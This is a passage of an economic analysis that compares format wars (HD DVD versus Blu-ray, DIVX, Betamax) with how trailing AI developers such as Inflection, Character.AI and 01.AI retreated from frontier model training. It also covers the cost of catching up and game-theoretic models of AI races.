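If B's maker earns 10 on each player, it can still recover during the first three groups by cutting its price, unless A's maker does too. After that, it would have to sell at a loss. Tipping is the point at which users and suppliers move to one standard and rival standards lose nearly all their value.

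Real markets can tip faster than this, because buyers also consider which product other people will choose later. A 1980s article quoted by Digital Trends described people avoiding Sony's Betamax video recorders because they feared film companies would abandon the format.

A lost standards war is nearly a pure case of the discouragement effect because both products already work, so the loser learns little about feasibility from the rival's success. In drug development, a rival's success can make an untested drug look more likely to work, which may compensate for a smaller prize. A company that already sells a working player can't expect this gain. The rival's sales may show that people want high-definition films, but this is little help to the company if people want them in the rival's format.

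### How HD DVD lost its suppliers

Toshiba's HD DVD and Sony's Blu-ray were competing disc formats for high-definition films. The two companies discussed a single format in April 2005 but failed to agree, according to ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc*. Toshiba launched its first player in March 2006. Sony's PlayStation 3 games console, which also played Blu-ray films, followed that November.

The contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD still looked open in 2007. Reuters' *Warner Bros. to Back Blu-ray DVD Format Exclusively* (2008) reports that Blu-ray discs outsold HD DVDs by nearly two to one in the United States that year, but that Paramount and DreamWorks Animation committed to HD DVD alone in August. Warner, which accounted for 18% to 20% of US DVD sales, released films in both formats.

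The table shows how quickly HD DVD then lost support. Most of the dates come from ABC News, and the details of Wal-Mart's decision come from Wal-Mart (2008).

| Date in 2008 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Warner chooses Blu-ray and says it will soon stop releasing HD DVDs |
| 14 January | Toshiba cuts the price of one player to $150 |
| 11 February | Netflix and Best Buy say they will phase out HD DVD |
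| 15 February | Wal-Mart says that Blu-ray will be the only high-definition format in its 4,000 US stores by June |
| 19 February | Toshiba says it will stop developing, making and marketing HD DVD players and recorders |

Warner wanted the format war to end. Its home entertainment president told Fortt (2008), in *Warner*, that people with high-definition televisions had stopped buying films because they were afraid of choosing the wrong format. A supplier that sells to both sides can therefore have a reason to end a close contest, even without a strong preference between the products. Blu-ray was the obvious choice for Warner because it was already ahead.

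The retailers then followed the studios. Netflix said it was dropping HD DVD because four of the six major studios released high-definition films only on Blu-ray, according to TechPowerUp's *Netflix Drops HD DVD* (2008). What Hi-Fi? quotes a Toshiba manager in Europe as saying that lower prices "worked well for a while", but a cheaper player could not make up for a shortage of films.

Toshiba's chief executive, Atsutoshi Nishida, first thought of withdrawing on the day of Warner's announcement. He expected it to leave HD DVD with only 20% to 30% of the films on sale, according to Sound & Vision's *Toshiba Ponders Next Move*. Associated Press' *HD-DVD done, Blu-ray wins* (2008) reports that he still had confidence in the technology but said that Toshiba "had no chance to win". Toshiba quit less than seven weeks after the announcement.

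### DIVX and its partial compatibility with DVD

DIVX was a version of DVD for people who would otherwise rent films. Circuit City, then the largest US electronics chain, announced it in September 1997, a few months after the first DVD players went on sale. Customers would pay $4 to $5 for a disc they could watch for 48 hours, and after that they would pay again to unlock it. DIVX players could also play ordinary DVDs, but DIVX discs worked only in DIVX players.

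This one-way compatibility made a DIVX player a safer purchase, but every player sold also added to the audience for ordinary DVDs. Some owners reportedly played only those discs. Studios therefore had little reason to release a film only on DIVX, and fewer than 100 titles were exclusive to it.

Circuit City also failed to persuade other large chains to stock DIVX players. It ended DIVX on 16 June 1999, less than nine months after the national launch. Dranove and Gandal estimate that by then people and shops had bought at most 165,000 DIVX players, compared with at least 1.9 million DVD players. There were 471 titles on DIVX and 3,317 on DVD. Circuit City had invested more than $207 million in DIVX, but it could keep selling DVD players, as it had before DIVX reached the shops.

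### Why Betamax lasted so long

Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, and Japan Victor (JVC) introduced the incompatible VHS a year later. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives yearly production for all the companies that made each format.

| Year | Beta recorders | VHS recorders | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.4 million | 0.3 million | 56% |
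| 1980 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.4 million | 41.0 million | 8% |
| 1988 | 0.1 million | 44.8 million | 0.3% |

Beta's share of the recorder market fell from the beginning, but the market was growing so fast that Beta production still rose every year until 1984.

The network effect was weak at first in the contest between VHS and Beta. Most early owners used their recorders to tape television programmes, and blank cassettes were easy to buy in either format. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of US owners bought no recorded films. Between 1982 and 1986, sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year. Shops stocked more films on VHS because more people owned VHS recorders, and that wider choice drew new buyers to VHS. Zenith, the leading US television brand, switched from Beta to VHS in 1984, and Beta production fell by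 44% the following year.

VHS owed its early lead to more than network effects. It also offered longer recording times, and Cusumano and colleagues emphasise that JVC recruited more partners than Sony and that its parent company, Matsushita, built far more manufacturing capacity. They argue that Beta might have survived as a second format if Sony had kept it clearly different, for example by making it the best choice for high-quality recording, but competitors soon matched each new feature.

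Sony began selling VHS recorders in 1988 but continued to make Betamax. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sony Finally Throws the Betamax on Scrapheap*, Sony announced the end of Betamax recorders in August 2002, after making fewer than 3,000 the year before. Fortune (2015) reported that Sony would keep selling blank Betamax cassettes until March 2016.

### What decided when companies quit

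The loss of complementary suppliers, which provide the films or other goods that make a product useful, best explains when Toshiba quit. Its HD DVD business was already losing heavily before Warner's decision. StorageNewsletter's *Operating Loss of $650 Million for the HD DVD Business of Toshiba* reports that the business lost ¥34 billion in fiscal 2006 and that Toshiba had expected it to lose another ¥50 billion in fiscal 2007. It lost ¥65 billion that year instead, on sales of ¥26 billion.

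Losses like these can be worthwhile if a company might still win. Suppose one more year of competition would cost Toshiba ¥50 billion and decide the war, and winning would be worth ¥300 billion. Toshiba should continue if its chance of winning is more than one in six. Warner's decision could push the chance below that level even if the player stayed the same.

Both Toshiba and the winner, Sony, lost money on each machine. *'Teardown' Analysis Of HD DVD Player Shows Toshiba Taking Big Loss* (InformationWeek, 2006) reports a research firm's estimate that the parts in a Toshiba player that sold for $499 cost $674. The same firm estimated that Sony lost between $241 and $307 on each PlayStation 3, according to *Sony's loss is at least $240 on every PS3* (Fortt, 2006). But Sony could hope to recover its losses by selling games, even to people who never watched a Blu-ray film.

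Continuing losses help explain why Toshiba quit so much faster than Sony had. Toshiba was selling players below cost, which was a waste of money once HD DVD had no chance of winning. Goldman Sachs estimated that leaving would improve Toshiba's profits by ¥40 billion to ¥50 billion a year. Sony was selling its last two Betamax models for about $750 and $2,050. Those prices may well have covered the cost of making a few thousand for enthusiasts, which would have given Sony little reason to stop.

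A company can quit a losing standard more easily if it can join the winning one, because it can keep using its brand, factories and dealers. Zenith could switch early because it sold recorders that other companies made. Sony, which had invented Betamax, resisted for four more years. The Los Angeles Times article *Sony to Expand Its VCR Line to Include VHS* reports that shops which had sold only Sony products were having to stock other brands' recorders, and quotes an analyst who thought Sony had missed most of the sales boom by waiting.

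Toshiba, however, abandoned HD DVD before it had decided to join the Blu-ray group. On the day it withdrew, Nishida said that the company had "no plan at all at this moment" to adopt Blu-ray, according to Engadget's *Toshiba* (2008). Toshiba continued to sell ordinary DVD players and applied to join the group almost 18 months later, in August 2009.

Toshiba, Sony and Circuit City each abandoned a standard but stayed in the product market, so a researcher would record three exits if counting abandoned formats but none if counting companies that left the market. Sony's exit can be dated to 1988, when it adopted VHS, or to 2002, when it stopped making Betamax recorders.

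### Evidence beyond the famous cases

Dranove and Gandal tested for network effects using 39 months of US DVD player sales. They found that player sales rose by about 5% for each percentage-point increase in the share of the top 100 US box office films available on DVD.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here because studios also release more films when more people own players. Dranove and Gandal tried to correct for this with the number of VCRs, CD players and camcorders people already owned, which should be related to the price of DVD players and the supply of films. They acknowledge that these numbers may also be related to other influences on DVD sales, so the 5% figure is uncertain.

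They also estimated that the announcement of DIVX cut sales of DVD players by about 20% in the last four months of 1997, a year before DIVX was widely available. The result is not statistically significant at the 5% level (t = −1.51), but it is consistent with the many comments on internet forums from people who had decided to wait. The end of DIVX had almost no effect on sales, probably because buyers already expected it.

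This evidence is about how buyers behave. The evidence on when companies quit comes instead from a few wars that are famous partly because they had a clear loser, while wars that ended in a draw are easier to forget. In 2006, an analyst quoted by InformationWeek expected HD DVD and Blu-ray to end in stalemate, with companies selling players for both. LG did introduce such a player in January 2007. If the analyst had been right, few people would now use HD DVD as an example of tipping.

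Other contests ended before they became standards wars. Sony, Toshiba and others agreed on a single DVD format in the 1990s to avoid another fight like the one between Betamax and VHS. RCA gave up its home video recorder in 1974 after Sony showed it the Betamax, before either company had customers for a home format. A fair estimate of how often trailing standards disappear would have to include agreements, early exits and draws.

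### How to tell whether another market will tip

A market is likely to tip toward a single standard if it meets all three conditions in the table. The last column lists circumstances in which two standards could both survive.

| Condition | High-definition discs | What would make tipping less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits grow with the number of users | More players led to more films | Most of the benefit does not depend on other users, as when people mainly taped television |
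| The products are incompatible | Blu-ray players could not play HD DVDs | Cheap products that work with both standards |
| Switching is expensive | Changing format meant buying a new player and new discs | Customers rent films and equipment instead of owning them |

The strength of the network effect also matters. If each 1,000 users in player A's lead had added only 0.1 to its value in the earlier example, A would have won 51% of the first group instead of 60%. After another 100,000 sales, it would still win only about 52% of new buyers, and B's maker would have little reason to quit.

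High switching costs help a losing standard keep its existing customers, but they do not protect it for long in a growing market. Some Betamax owners stayed because they had large tape collections. But new buyers have no collection to replace, and they have good reason to avoid a product that may be hard to switch away from. Companies made more VHS recorders in 1985 alone than Beta recorders from 1975 to 1988. A trailing company should therefore look at what new customers are choosing, even if its existing customers are loyal.

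## What trailing AI developers have done since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and many companies soon tried to match it. Few of those that fell behind have closed. More often, they stopped trying to build the best general-purpose model and found something else to sell, much as Toshiba gave up HD DVD but kept selling DVD players.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best available. Much of its cost comes from pre-training, the stage in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. A company can stop building frontier models in several ways.

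| Level of exit | What the company does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasing to train frontier models | Stops training models meant to match the best | Training of smaller models |
| Licensing | Puts another company's model in its products | Its own training, including at the frontier |
| Narrowing to applications | Sells products for particular users or industries | Training of specialised models |
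| Being absorbed | Loses its staff and technology to another company | The same work under a new owner |
| Closing | Shuts down the business | Nothing, unless someone buys the assets |

These levels overlap, so counting every level would record Character.AI several times. A count of closures alone would miss almost every exit since 2023.

### Five companies that retreated

The table separates three possible causes of each retreat. All three were present for three of the four startups, so the cases cannot show how much each cause mattered.

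| Company and date | Rival success | Lack of money | Acquisition or hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Its chatbot had fallen behind | No clear sign | Microsoft hired most of its staff |
| Adept, June 2024 | Larger companies were competing with it | It cited the burden of fundraising | Amazon hired most of its staff |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Other companies' models were available to use | It said training cost too much | Google hired its founders and a fifth of its staff |
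| 01.AI, December 2024 to March 2025 | DeepSeek released strong models free | It said only giants could afford the largest models | Alibaba took on its training staff |
| Apple, January 2026 | It judged Google's technology the most capable | No | None |

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that two of its three founders were leaving for Microsoft and that it would build custom models for businesses, which it said it had "long planned" to do. The announcement did not mention competition. Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft* reports that Pi had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier, so a shortage of cash probably doesn't explain the change of business, though the company might have needed far more to catch up.

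Microsoft also paid Inflection, which it said was necessary to make Inflection's investors whole and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets (Fortune, 2024). Critics thought Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid a merger review. Microsoft denied this, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation. The deal differs from a killer acquisition because Microsoft wanted the staff to build Microsoft's own products.

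Adept, which was building software agents for office work, gave a more direct explanation. According to GeekWire, it said that continuing with its original plan "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Amazon hired its chief executive and other founders and licensed its technology. About 20 of Adept's roughly 100 employees remained. Adept seems to have started looking for a buyer before Amazon's offer. Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech* cites a report from that May that Adept had approached several companies, including Meta.

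In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, an interview from January 2025, the investor who founded 01.AI in China said that only technology giants could afford to train the largest models and that his company would continue with models no larger than its existing Yi-Lightning. In mid-December 2024, 01.AI had told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that they would be reassigned. Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI, took them on. Lee denied having sold the teams.

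By March, 01.AI had stopped training its own large models and relied entirely on those of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 can explain that decision, but not 01.AI's restructuring, which began before either release. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* nevertheless attributes the whole retreat to DeepSeek's releases.

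Apple licensed a rival's model while continuing to train its own. In a joint statement with Apple on 12 January, Google (2026) announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini because Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation". Bloomberg had earlier reported a planned price of about $1 billion a year, which Apple could easily afford (*Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026).

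In June, it became clearer how Apple and Google divide the work. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rebuilt Siri runs on a custom model based on Gemini and hosted by Google, with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), an Apple executive said that Apple had trained four other models on proprietary data and refined them using Gemini's outputs. Apple therefore depends on Google for its most demanding work but still trains models itself.

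### Character.AI's retreat, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, stopped competing to build frontier models two years before it went bankrupt. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Character.AI's founders were returning to Google, which had licensed its technology. Character.AI said in a statement that "many more pre-trained models are now available" and that it would use them more, alongside its own (quoted in Willison, 2024).

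*Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, by Durán, reports that Character.ai's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later gave cost as one reason for leaving the race. He told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive". Perella also described a split between staff who wanted to train the best models and those who wanted to work on the popular chatbot. The Google deal was worth $2.7 billion and left the company with enough money for 18 months.

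Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive, called the deal "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" in themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. This plays down the loss of the founders and the end of the company's effort to build frontier models. That effort had been part of the company's appeal to investors. According to Futurism, one investor had praised the company's ability to improve its own models with data from users' conversations.

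Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes lawsuits from families who said their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. None of these explanations mentions a rival's success.

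The company announced the winning bidders on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its AI models, and plans to keep it running. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The sales still needed court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The two bids total about 2% of the value of the Google deal, although the assets differ.

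In 2024, Character.AI decided to stop competing at the frontier, citing cost and the availability of other companies' models. A researcher who dated its exit to its bankruptcy two years later would probably attribute the exit to lawsuits.

### Companies that kept spending

Meta fell behind and then spent much more. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and its target for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion (Prior, 2026). Both figures include data centres for its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg said in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) that Meta had committed $100 billion or more before seeing the models its new AI team was building. Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

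Meta's new models narrowed the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2026 the company said Muse Spark 1.3 had caught up with them (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). It made a similar statement about its Wonder models on 12 October (Bell, 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*). In *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, published the next day, Forlini (2026) also described Meta as having reached the frontier. If Meta had quit after its disappointing Llama 4 models in 2025, that decision might have looked just as reasonable as Inflection's.

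Microsoft and Amazon invested in leading developers and trained their own models. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, released a test version of its MAI-1 model in August 2025. That October, it revised its agreement with OpenAI so it could pursue artificial general intelligence independently. Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, shortly after raising its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion. Both companies can therefore profit from a rival's success, which makes it harder to tell how committed they are to catching up.

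Elon Musk's xAI entered the race in 2023 and kept training its Grok models. SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI. The acquisition did not end the project, because SpaceX wanted the work to continue. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML, and released a new large model that December.

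Several Chinese developers also persisted. TechNode (2025) reported that Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI predicted China's model developers would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Lee had just given up training large models, and his prediction also made that decision look sensible. According to The Next Web, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax have since listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot was planning to list at a valuation of $30 billion. 01.AI now adapts models from Z.AI, as well as from DeepSeek and Alibaba, for its customers.

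A list of leading developers can omit those that dropped out. TechNode's six leading Chinese startups were 01.AI, Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. The Next Web's later list of the original "AI Tigers" replaces Baichuan, which narrowed its work to medical AI in 2025, with DeepSeek. At least two of the six companies on the earlier list have retreated, compared with one of the six on the later list. Neither list includes small developers that quit without an announcement.

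### How other developers matched OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI reported in the accompanying announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. Its earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12%, and the public preview of o1 solved about 45%.

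OpenAI disclosed the general approach, which was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever leads to good ones. The results improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought.

OpenAI withheld the training recipe, the data, the size of the model and the amount of computing power used for the results in its charts. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. The company cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text, which rivals could have used to train their own models.

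Other developers still produced reasoning models within months.

| Date | Developer and model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1; Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
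| 10 June 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | 271 |

R1 was the most informative of these releases because DeepSeek published both the model and a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had already pre-trained, and used it to generate a group of answers to each mathematics or coding question. A program scored each answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the code. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

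This method alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek later put the cost of this reasoning training at $294,000. The final training run for the base model had cost about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments, so a company starting from nothing would have had to spend much more.

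Other developers probably learned from OpenAI's success where to concentrate, but some already had much of what they needed. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Some of the speed in the table therefore reflects work that began before the announcement.

Copying may also have helped. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied having copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it said its base model's web training data might contain text written by other AI models. Lee described DeepSeek's achievement as reverse-engineering, according to Liang and Li. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. R1 is also unlikely to have been mainly a copy because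 o1's chains of thought were hidden.

R1 gave the next followers much more help than o1 had. When DeepSeek trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model with the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1, the model scored 47% on AIME. Training it instead on examples generated by R1 brought the score to 72.6%. o1 had shown that reasoning models were possible, but other developers still had to find a method. After January 2025, anyone could train a model on R1's outputs. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how many Chinese developers have continued to release their models openly since then.

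### The capability gap and the cost of closing it

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

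These estimates compare released models, so they understate the gap if the leaders hold back stronger ones. They can also understate it if followers train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper puts results from many tests on a single scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. An earlier estimate by Ho and others, based on how well models predicted text, was about threefold a year.

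At the sixfold rate, a developer seven months behind could match the leader's model with about 35% of the computing power the leader used. After a year it would need 17%, and after two years about 3%. These figures assume the follower learns about the improved methods, which is more likely when developers publish them, as DeepSeek did. They leave out the cost of staff and failed experiments.

Keeping up with the leader is much more expensive than matching its old models, because the leader keeps increasing its spending. Suppose the leader quadruples the computing power it uses each year, which is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for frontier models. Compared with what the leader used last year, matching its new model takes four times as much computing power, while matching last year's model takes a sixth as much. Staying level would therefore take 24 times as much computing power as staying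 a year behind.

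## Whether the evidence predicts that trailing AI developers would quit

If one AI developer succeeded, the trailing developers most likely to stop training frontier models would be those that need money from new investors. Companies with large profits from other businesses would mostly continue. The number that stopped would also depend on whether trailing developers could see the success and copy it.

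### The argument for persistence

The argument that trailing developers would continue has five premises: a leader's success shows that the goal is reachable, followers can reproduce that success at falling cost, no patent blocks them, second place is still worth a lot, and backers will keep funding them.

A success shows that a goal is reachable, and other developers matched o1 within months. But by the earlier break-even rule, this news encourages followers most when they had doubted that the goal could be reached. Developers that already expect larger models to be better learn little from seeing another larger model do better. The success also shows only that a company with the leader's money can reach the goal. Inflection and Character.AI both retreated after GPT-4 showed what was possible.

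A trailing developer can stay in business by cheaply reproducing the leader's old results, but it can't take the lead that way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. On these assumptions, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. A follower that did no research of its own would halve its distance from a stopped leader every six and a half months but never catch up.

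Other developers can copy the leader too, which reduces what a copy can earn. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. It found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year because better models arrived, not because companies cut prices. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge even if they win little of the market.

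Patents have not kept followers out, as rivals' quick response to o1 showed. Secrecy may be a greater barrier. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that may discover a faster method while developing a product. In the model, firms hide the method if the prize is large enough and the law is likely to let them keep using it after a rival patents it. The prize for leading in AI is very large, so developers have good reason to keep their methods secret.

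Second place has been worth a lot in drugs and science, but almost nothing in standards wars. AI has so far been closer to drugs. On OpenRouter, three developers each had more than 5% of paid revenue in 2026, with an average share of 27% in Zhang and colleagues' model. But an AI developer has to keep paying for new models to stay second, whereas the maker of the second drug in a class can earn money for years without inventing another. The typical frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to rivals' newer models. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

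Whether backers will keep paying depends on the company. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model must reach annualized sales of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its training cost. In 2025, after subtracting the cost of running their models for customers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue did not cover the models' loss of value, unless OpenAI's spending on non-paying users is excluded. Google and Meta can cover such losses with profits from their other businesses. Startups have to persuade investors, and Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI mentioned fundraising or cost when they retreated.

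AI developers also have a reason to stay that drug companies lack. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do many kinds of thinking at least as well as people. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had left the race. Suppose a company would gain 100 by winning and lose 100 in a catastrophe. Staying gives it a 20% chance of winning and a 40% chance of catastrophe, while leaving only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 38%. Staying is worth −20 and leaving is worth −38, so the company should stay even though it would prefer that there were no race. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that can't afford to build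 its next model.

### The argument for exit

The argument that trailing developers would quit also starts with cost. In the earlier example, staying level with the leader took 24 times as much computing power as staying a year behind. But a poorer developer may fall behind more slowly than its budget suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research. A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would then advance half as fast, not counting any gains from copying. Rising costs are therefore a better reason to stop frontier training than to leave AI altogether.

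The leader's advantage may also compound if its models speed up its own research. Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A follower three months behind on the same path would be halfway through when the leader finished.

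Leads have not compounded in this way so far. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a developer ahead of the other leading developers, that developer lost between 39% and 50% of its lead within a year. Their data run from 2024 to 2026, so they don't show what would happen once AI did most of the research.

The OpenRouter data are evidence against users settling on one AI system the way they settled on VHS. Buyers can switch models by changing one piece of text in their code, and the same applications keep replacing old models with new ones. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, similarly reported that spending on Anthropic's flagship model was levelling off as cheaper models proved good enough. But OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch. The data leave out developers' own chatbots and large companies with negotiated contracts,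 which probably switch more slowly, so users in those markets could still settle on one system.

Investors may withdraw. In October 2026, Patience reported that Anthropic's growth had slowed and that rising interest rates had hurt CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power for AI. Companies with profits from other businesses or government support could continue without new investors, but most startups could not. Lack of money is the best-supported reason to expect exits, because several of the companies that retreated cited it.

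### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug company can react when a regulator approves a rival's product. AI developers have had no equivalent event, although this may change. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan says commits them to safety controls and audits without limiting their speed.

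A safety check would provide less evidence about feasibility than a drug approval does, because users can judge for themselves what a model can do. By delaying the leader, a failed check might still encourage followers, as the FDA's rejections of rival drugs did. But it would discourage them if they expected their own models to fail for the same reason.

AI progress also comes through frequent releases. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effects of individual releases because so many overlapped. A researcher looking for a rise in exits after one rival's success, as Krieger did after drug failures, would face the same problem. A company may retreat after falling behind over several releases, and the last one before it announces the retreat may have had little to do with the decision.

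Copying is also easier in AI than in drug development. A drug company can learn from a rival's success that a target works, but it still has to test its own molecule. An AI developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, or build on an open-weight model. A rival's success can therefore make it unnecessary for a company to train its own frontier models. For example, 01.AI stopped training large models when it could use DeepSeek's.

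Drug companies must register their trials, but AI developers can keep their best models private. A trailing developer may therefore be much further behind than it thinks, or it may seem far behind but have an unreleased model nearly as good as the leader's.

Governments may also keep a trailing developer going for strategic reasons. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan describes the fear that a country that restrains its own companies will lose its lead to a foreign programme. A government with this fear might support a national developer with little chance of leading the world, much as Cuba developed its own COVID-19 vaccines.

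### Recent models of AI races

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 study of preemption in patent races, and Andrew Koh published two models of AI races in 2026. Development has no direct cost in either model, so no firm runs out of money or decides that the remaining prize is too small to keep going. Firms stop only because further progress could cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. The models are therefore better evidence about whether rivals would all hold back than about whether a firm would quit because it had fallen behind.

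*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start level and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm that stops still earns money from its existing technology, but its profits fall as its rival advances. If firms can see each other stop and further progress eventually becomes too risky to be worthwhile, both will stop. If they learn only after a delay that their rival has stopped, the first to stop takes a risk. The table uses the numbers from one of the paper's examples, in which each firm currently earns 1 per period.

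| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Neither firm ever stops | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never finds out and continues | 0.74 |
| The firm stops, and its rival finds out after two periods on average and also stops | 3.24 |
| Both firms stop now | 10 |

Stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival finds out within 15 periods on average. With a longer delay, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. Even with an average delay of two periods, neither firm will stop if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other would ever be willing to stop.

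One example in *Racing to Ruin* mentions discouragement, but it is not evidence that trailing firms would quit. The example is a contest in which a small lead wins most of the prize, and Fudenberg and Koh attribute the discouragement to a trailing firm having little to gain from advancing. However, the formula they use is for a firm whose rival is stuck at the start, so it describes a leader that already has most of the prize.

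*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and restart AI development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they can restrain themselves by keeping AI level with safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Under the strategy that produces restraint, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. The model thus predicts that trailing firms persist, but only because it assumes that continuing costs them nothing.

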